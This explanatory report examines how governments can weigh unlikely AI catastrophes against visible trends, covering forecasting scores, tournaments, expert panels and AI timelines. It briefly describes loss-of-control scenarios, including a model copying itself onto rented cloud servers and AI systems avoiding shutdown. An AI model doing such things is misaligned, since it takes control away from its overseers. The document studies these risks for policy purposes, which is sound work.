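# Planning for unlikely AI catastrophes: how policy can weigh them against more likely trends

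## What makes an unlikely catastrophe hard to plan for?

Governments prepare for many events that may never happen, such as pandemics, dam failures and attacks on the power grid. Advances in artificial intelligence have added several more. For example, AI could help someone start an engineered pandemic, or people could lose control of the AI systems themselves. Many forecasters think such outcomes are improbable in the near term, but the harm would be enormous. Officials have to decide how much money, staff and attention to give these improbable disasters while also dealing with changes that already show up in the data, such as AI taking over office tasks.

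Officials usually decide what to prepare for by listing threats in a risk register, scoring each for likelihood and impact, and giving priority to those that rank highest. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call this "predict-then-act" and describe a British case where it went wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020. The register was roughly right, since a pandemic did arrive, but the preparations failed because the influenza plans had not allowed for people without symptoms spreading the new coronavirus.

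AI risks are hard even to rank, because there is so little evidence to base a ranking on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, acknowledge that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears, it may be too late. But they add that governments must set priorities, and that no government worries much about an alien invasion, for example. Speculation about a danger therefore can't be enough on its own to justify funding.

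### The outcomes at issue

A low-probability, high-impact outcome is an event that forecasters judge unlikely in a given period but that would do very great harm. Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns four such outcomes, which Mengesha and colleagues also chose for their planning exercise. AI could give a small group the knowledge to design and release a pathogen. It could make cyberattacks powerful enough to disable electricity, water or banking across a country. AI systems could escape human control in a way that is impossible or extremely costly to reverse. A government, company or faction that held the strongest systems could use them to seize power or to make its hold on power permanent.

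Unlikely catastrophes compete for attention with likely trends, which are changes already visible in data that analysts expect to continue. Bengio and colleagues list AI-written scams and fraud, signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations such as writing, and "companion" chatbots with tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show growing loneliness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly counts criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as harms that have already arrived to a considerable extent, and effects on jobs and education as slowly accumulating. It holds that nobody yet understands well what conditions could trigger the catastrophic risks.

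The two groups are not as separate as such lists make them appear. Criminals already use AI in ordinary computer intrusions, and an attack that blacked out a whole country would lie at the far end of the same range of outcomes. Statisticians call that end, where events are rare and losses are large, the tail. A government can have excellent data on the more common events in the range and almost none on the tail.

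Experts also disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is unlikely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 specialists, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition have produced far lower figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other researchers, as Bengio and colleagues record, think AI systems will never acquire the abilities that a loss of control would require. A policymaker may therefore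 face a probability that everyone agrees is small, or one that some experts call negligible and others intolerable. A rule that handles one of these cases well may be useless for the other.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a stated probability for a precisely defined event by a fixed date. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a typical question from a tournament running in August 2020: will Benjamin Netanyahu cease to be prime minister of Israel before 1 January 2021? The wording and the date leave little room for dispute about who was right, so the organisers can score the forecasts. They commonly use squared error, where a forecaster who states a probability *q* receives (1 − *q*)² points if the event happens and *q*² if it does not, and the lowest average wins. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces the term "superforecaster"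 to people who consistently beat their peers in such tournaments.

Scoring a forecaster over many questions also shows their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will occur. A single forecast can't show this, because someone who gave an event a 10% chance and then saw it happen may have been wrong or merely unlucky. Only a long run of settled questions can distinguish the two, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that no such run exists yet for the arrival of human-level AI.

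Forecasters usually take a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and combine it with what they know about the case at hand. This works fairly well for elections and coups. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works much less well for AI catastrophes by comparing them with the risks of new medicines. A regulator who worries that a drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a comparable description of an AI-enabled catastrophe, let alone a count of how often one occurs. Relying on base rates alone is an example of what the paper calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

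A scenario is a detailed, coherent account of one way the future could go, presented as possible but not necessarily probable. In one that Mengesha and colleagues sketch, an AI model that its developer has not yet released copies itself onto rented cloud computers. An official can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would have to order a shutdown, and the answers don't depend on how likely the scenario is. The case for using scenarios is that projecting trends forward "doesn't anticipate shocks" (The Strategist, *Wildcard scenarios*, 2026). Military planners have long accepted this, and Sarma and colleagues observe that they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how probable it is.

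If a government does have probabilities, the standard way to use them is to calculate expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of an event that would kill a million people means an expected 10,000 deaths, the same as a harm that is certain to kill 10,000. By this measure, a remote disaster can deserve as much effort as a familiar daily one. But the result depends heavily on the small probability. Changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the expected toll to 1,000, which could move the threat from the top of a risk register to the bottom. For AI, there is no record of past events to show which figure is right.

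### Randomness and ignorance

Unlikely catastrophes are hard to plan for partly because the word "probability" covers two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), whose title uses the slang for a person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, illustrates the difference with a die. You can't know which face will come up on the next roll because the roll is random, but if you haven't been able to look at the die, you also don't know what someone has written on its faces.

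Suppose you have seen three of a die's six faces, and one has a star and two are blank. A fair estimate of the chance of rolling a star next is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The chance you can be sure of is only 1/6, because you know of just one star among the six faces. The chance could be as high as 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars too. These figures differ only because you haven't seen every face, and someone who reports only the 1/3 hides how much of it is guesswork.

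Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Ordinary computer intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, so methods suited to randomness work well there. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count. In one study, the estimates of worried and sceptical experts differed by a factor of 250, which would be hard to explain if both groups had the same information about the possible outcomes.

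Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not uncertainty that comes from chance, such as the next roll of a fair die. Safety tests and experiments have reduced some of the ignorance about AI models, though Lohn thinks most of that work remains to be done. Research spending may therefore be worth more for AI than for a hazard like earthquakes, where the long-run odds are better known and much of the remaining uncertainty is chance.

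The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI is harder still, because analysts cannot list all the possible events. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, how the system works, or what the possible outcomes are, and with AI they disagree on all three.

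### How small risks add up

People judge small probabilities badly by intuition, even when nobody disputes the numbers. In *The Security Guard*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a watchman at a pillow shop who hears noises at night. The cause has always been the wind, so he learns to stay in his booth. His rule that a noise is just the wind is right 99.9% of the time, but following it makes him useless, because the shop employs him for the other 0.1%.

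Suppose an adviser is asked about 100 independent threats, each with a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, and says that none of them will happen. Each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, but the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one threat happens is therefore about 63%, so the adviser will probably be right at least 98 times and will probably also have missed a disaster. In the other 37% of cases, the adviser has a perfect record, and nobody has reason to suspect that the advice was uninformative.

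The adviser's sum assumes that the threats are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. AI risks may well not be independent. A single very capable model in the wrong hands could raise the danger of both a pandemic and a cyberattack. If all 100 threats happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would fall to 1%, but that would also be the chance of all 100 happening. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes their panel rated are probably correlated, and the panel did not estimate the chance that at least one would occur. The adviser's sum should therefore not be applied to those 18 risks.

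An unlikely catastrophe is also hard to plan for because the risk builds up over a longer period than one government's term. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 18% over 20 years (1 minus 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times), but only about 4% over a four-year term. A government that ignores the danger will therefore most likely leave office without the catastrophe having happened, and so will the next one. If successive governments all reason this way, there is a fair chance that one of them will be caught unprepared.

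But the 18% assumes that the risk is known to be 1% every year, independent of earlier years. Suppose instead that experts give a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it brings a 10% risk of disaster each year, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but over 20 years it comes to about 9% rather than 18%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the technology is dangerous at all, and that stays the same from year to year. Each year without a disaster is then evidence that the technology is harmless. After 20 such years, the chance that it is dangerous has dropped from 10% to little more than 1%. This evidence is less reassuring for AI because the systems keep changing, and a decade without disaster from weak models would prove little about strong ones.

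### Why each method goes wrong on rare events

Forecasting and scenario writing tend to fail on rare events in opposite directions. Forecasting fails partly because of how it is scored. If an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a squared-error score of 0.0099 (lower is better), and one who rounds down to zero can expect 0.0100, a difference of only 0.0001. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports that in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of ordinary forecasters 0.195, a gap hundreds of times larger. A contestant can thus neglect small chances with almost no effect on their ranking. Some rules are harsher (a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said zero about something that then happened), but under any rule that averages over many questions, rare events make up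 little of the evidence. Forecasters with good overall scores may still be right about rare events, but those scores are weak evidence that they are.

Scenario work is meant to widen what officials can imagine. Scenarios are not scored, and no step in writing one tests how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that readers find a scenario more probable the more vivid and detailed it is, although each event a writer adds can only make the whole scenario less probable.

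Montgomery and Nelson illustrate each failure with an example from American security policy. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the aviation regulator had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they considered the plot highly unlikely. In the years after, the "one percent doctrine" took hold, under which officials had to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. Montgomery and Nelson blame it for the fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The first mistake understandably led to the second, but the doctrine sets no limit on how many threats a government must treat as certain. A government that faced 100 threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, would have to treat them all as certain, when on average it should expect only one to be real.

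## How well do forecasters anticipate surprising AI developments?

Forecasters have assigned probabilities to AI developments for several years, and enough deadlines have passed to check their accuracy. Most expected much slower progress than took place. It is harder to tell whether they also underrate catastrophes, partly because of how tournaments score forecasts.

### How scoring works

Contestants in a forecasting tournament can usually revise their probabilities as news comes in, until a question's deadline. The usual squared-error rule for scoring forecasts is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier.

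Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*. Weighting the two possible penalties by their probabilities gives an expected penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so contestants do best on average by saying what they believe. But the penalty depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, not on their ratio. Rounding a 1% risk down to zero therefore adds the same penalty as saying 51% about a fair coin, even though only the first error would matter to a health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccines.

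The logarithmic score is more sensitive to ratios. Its penalty is −ln(*q*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1% for a series of events that each have a true chance of 1%, the first forecaster's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than the second's, but the expected logarithmic score is about 25% worse. However, the penalty is infinite when a forecaster says 0% and the event happens, so one careless forecast can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

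Neither rule can make up for a shortage of rare events, because the 0.1% forecaster gets the better score under both whenever nothing happens. In a batch of 38 independent questions, each with a true chance of 1%, the probability that nothing happens is 0.99^38, or 68%, so the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten would usually get the better score.

It takes about 630 independent questions to tell a forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance from one who gives it 0.1%, with at most a 5% risk of error either way. About six events should occur if 1% is right and fewer than one if 0.1% is right, so three or more would favour the 1% forecast. Nobody has 630 resolved questions about AI catastrophes, and no government would want to collect them by waiting to see whether catastrophes happen.

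Even on everyday questions, accuracy scores only weakly distinguish good forecasters from one another. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above superforecasters for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. Overall, the institute could not statistically distinguish the best AI systems from the superforecasters, whose forecasts it had last collected in 2024. AI systems can answer many more questions than people can, but forecasts about catastrophes still take just as long to resolve.

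### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to score forecasters on global dangers. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and later in mixed teams. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments because it wanted to learn whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

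Superforecasters and experts mostly failed to converge on the risk of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster finished with a 9% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The gap was widest on AI. Some participants later complained about slow comment threads and teammates they knew mostly as anonymous usernames, so the format may partly explain why the groups didn't converge.

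The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out before the end, so the 20% and 6% figures come from people who were willing to spend months debating extinction. Other specialists might have answered differently.

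Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also asked shorter-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that came about:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
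| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

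The experts did better on AI because they expected more progress, but the same optimism made their green technology forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Forecasters therefore do not always underestimate new technology. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

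Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would miss every catastrophe. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

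The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and how likely they thought any of the long-run catastrophes were. One explanation is that skill at forecasting two or three years ahead doesn't carry over to a century. Another is that the short-range questions could not distinguish the participants who worried most about AI from those who worried least. The two groups had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they would have scored about the same whatever happened. Either way, the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction to the experts' 6%, or the reverse.

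There is a little evidence on much longer forecasts. Superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving political variables, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So some foresight over decades seems possible where change is slow and there are plenty of past cases, but neither condition holds for advanced AI.

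### How AI timelines have moved

Forecasters have also brought forward their estimates of when AI will match human abilities. Sarma and colleagues compare a 2022 survey of AI researchers with a very similar one from 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, estimates of the wait for human-level AI fell from 50 years to about five.

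These dates are rough estimates. The researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after machines can do every task better than people, though it might seem likely to follow soon after. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the move from 2060 to 2047.

The direction of the revisions is more informative than the dates. Well-calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they expect to move to an earlier date next year, they should move now. A single large revision may just mean that the news was surprising, but repeated revisions in the same direction make it more likely that forecasters are adjusting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues find the trend more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. That agreement is weaker evidence than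 it seems, since the people behind all three methods watch the same AI releases.

### The expert panel since 2025

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel, known as LEAP, about AI every month, which makes it easier to see mistakes early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as an attempt to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Superforecasters answer the same questions.

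One of LEAP's early questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027 and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). It happened about a year later. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists two of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, among the problems that mathematicians resolved in 2026 with substantial help from AI.

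The panel's reasoning shows how a base rate can mislead. Many of those who gave low figures cited the single solution in 25 years, but people had worked without capable AI for that entire period. Some also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so their low figures may partly reflect how they read the question. A quarter of the experts had given at least even odds by 2030, which the median does not show. AI researchers outside the panel were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

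The panel's forecasts about programming went out of date even faster. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a coding test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The exact score is therefore unreliable, but no previous model had solved more than one.

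In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best system at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This was still below both forecasts, but most of the increase they expected had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

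Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, while AI experts came somewhat closer to what happened. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd sits on the panel, had argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 and chose which forecasts to check, so the selection may favour that view. But Todd's own forecasts were among the misses, including a 7% chance of the mathematics breakthrough by the end of 2027.

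Todd gives two reasons for underestimating AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd was unsure whether the faster pace would last and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a system that fails nearly every question may be only a few such improvements away from passing.

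Forecasting is also difficult because some abilities appear abruptly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where language models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, mostly recruited online, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score on this test of very hard mathematics was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a software engineering test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them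 later, which suggests that believing advanced AI was near does not explain the group's accuracy.

Even the most aggressive forecasters have been surprised. In their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues considered an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the work. They inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had a probability below 4% under the most bullish version of their own model. METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the past pace, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising. Still, the whole team now expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

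LEAP's experts remain far more cautious. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by that year. The panel's definition is demanding, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost to five times that of human labour. Differences in definition probably explain some, but not all, of the gap with Lifland and colleagues.

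### From capabilities to catastrophes

Forecasters have been too cautious in predicting what AI systems can do, but this doesn't mean their estimates of catastrophe are too low. A catastrophe requires more than a capable system. Someone would also have to misuse it or lose control of it, and safeguards would have to fail on an enormous scale. A forecaster could expect AI's abilities to arrive years too late and still estimate the risk of catastrophe correctly, or even overestimate it.

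Forecasters have a mixed record on AI's wider effects. Todd and most others correctly expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now. The forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. This miss is the most relevant to catastrophe, though the rating covers only what a model could help people do, and an attack would require much more.

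Errors in forecasting AI capabilities can also indirectly affect estimates of catastrophic risk. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

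If a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, ignores the possibilities in between, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the recent surprises persuade the forecaster to raise that chance to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. By the forecaster's own reasoning, underestimating AI's progress would therefore have made the estimate of catastrophe too low. But the 2% and the 10% are untested, and if both are ten times too high, so is the overall estimate.

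LEAP's published figure for the likelihood of rapid progress can't be used directly as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. If every expert were sure that 30% of the panel would choose it, the published figure would be 30%, even if none of them thought rapid progress at all likely.

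Governments should leave a wide margin for error in any plan that depends on AI lacking some ability until a given year, because such forecasts have repeatedly failed, sometimes within weeks. The catastrophe estimates have no comparable record of success or failure.

Smaller disasters may provide some evidence sooner. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event occurred, it was as likely as not to come by 2035. That implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035, so a decade without one would not greatly surprise either group and would provide little evidence about how likely larger catastrophes are.

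## Can a probability of AI catastrophe guide policy?

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Nobody can check these forecasts against outcomes yet, so officials can't use track records to choose among them. Researchers disagree about whether officials should use such estimates at all, and those who would use them disagree about how to correct and combine them.

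### The spread of estimates

The lowest figure in the table below comes from sceptics in a 2023 study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites the 2022 tournament's figures for AI. Most of the statements by public figures come from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

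| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 study (median) | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom", no date | 10–20% |
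| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome, no date | 10–25% |
| Concerned experts in the 2023 study (median) | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", no date | 99.99% |

Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and the sceptics' covers most of a century, so they disagree even more than the percentages suggest. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

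In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Hubinger agreed and gave the estimate shown in the table. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more worried, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a number. A Pentagon official rejected the warning, and critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. That motive doesn't fit Coxon well. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) relays Coxon's account of resigning two months before Anthropic shares would have vested. The insiders are probably sincere, and they see models before the public does, but none of them has explained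 why the risk should be 10% rather than 1%.

### Eight weeks of argument

For the 2023 study of why informed people disagree so much, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned group. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups does not measure the spread of expert opinion.

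Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and by video call. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the concerned participants 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

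Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

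That average hides how much the sceptics' estimate could change. Ezra Karger, one of the study's organisers, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. They expected to learn little from the question because they were confident of the answer.

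Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast change will come, although nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years.

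The rest of the disagreement comes from starting assumptions that the debate couldn't test. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, as it has in the past, while the concerned group started from the fact that humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, which suggested to them that a more intelligent species is dangerous to others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A government can't expect to settle these differences by convening another panel.

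### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify public policy. A forecaster can try to convince a doubter by appealing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking for trust in their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three approaches fail for AI extinction.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They have to decide who counts as similar, but reasonable choices give roughly similar answers. For AI, forecasters have proposed comparisons as different as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

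Theory is more useful for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physics and data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not establish how likely people are to lose control of it.

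That leaves judgement, which officials might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show how little a record reveals about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never goes below 1%. They answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, you would need on the order of a hundred million questions. With the Brier score you would need about a trillion. These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, but no person could answer that many either. (The 630 questions in the earlier comparison were enough only because every one of them concerned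 a rare event.)

The essay also gives reasons to expect forecasters to exaggerate the risk. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those aside. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. They don't object to forecasts of AI's performance on tests or its economic effects, where a forecaster can build a track record.

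### Deciding without a stated number

In a comment beneath the essay, one reader objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the existential risk, and the reader asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. They also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The principle about freedom doesn't fully answer this. It concerns who must justify themselves to whom, and the people a catastrophe would harm haven't agreed to run the risk either.

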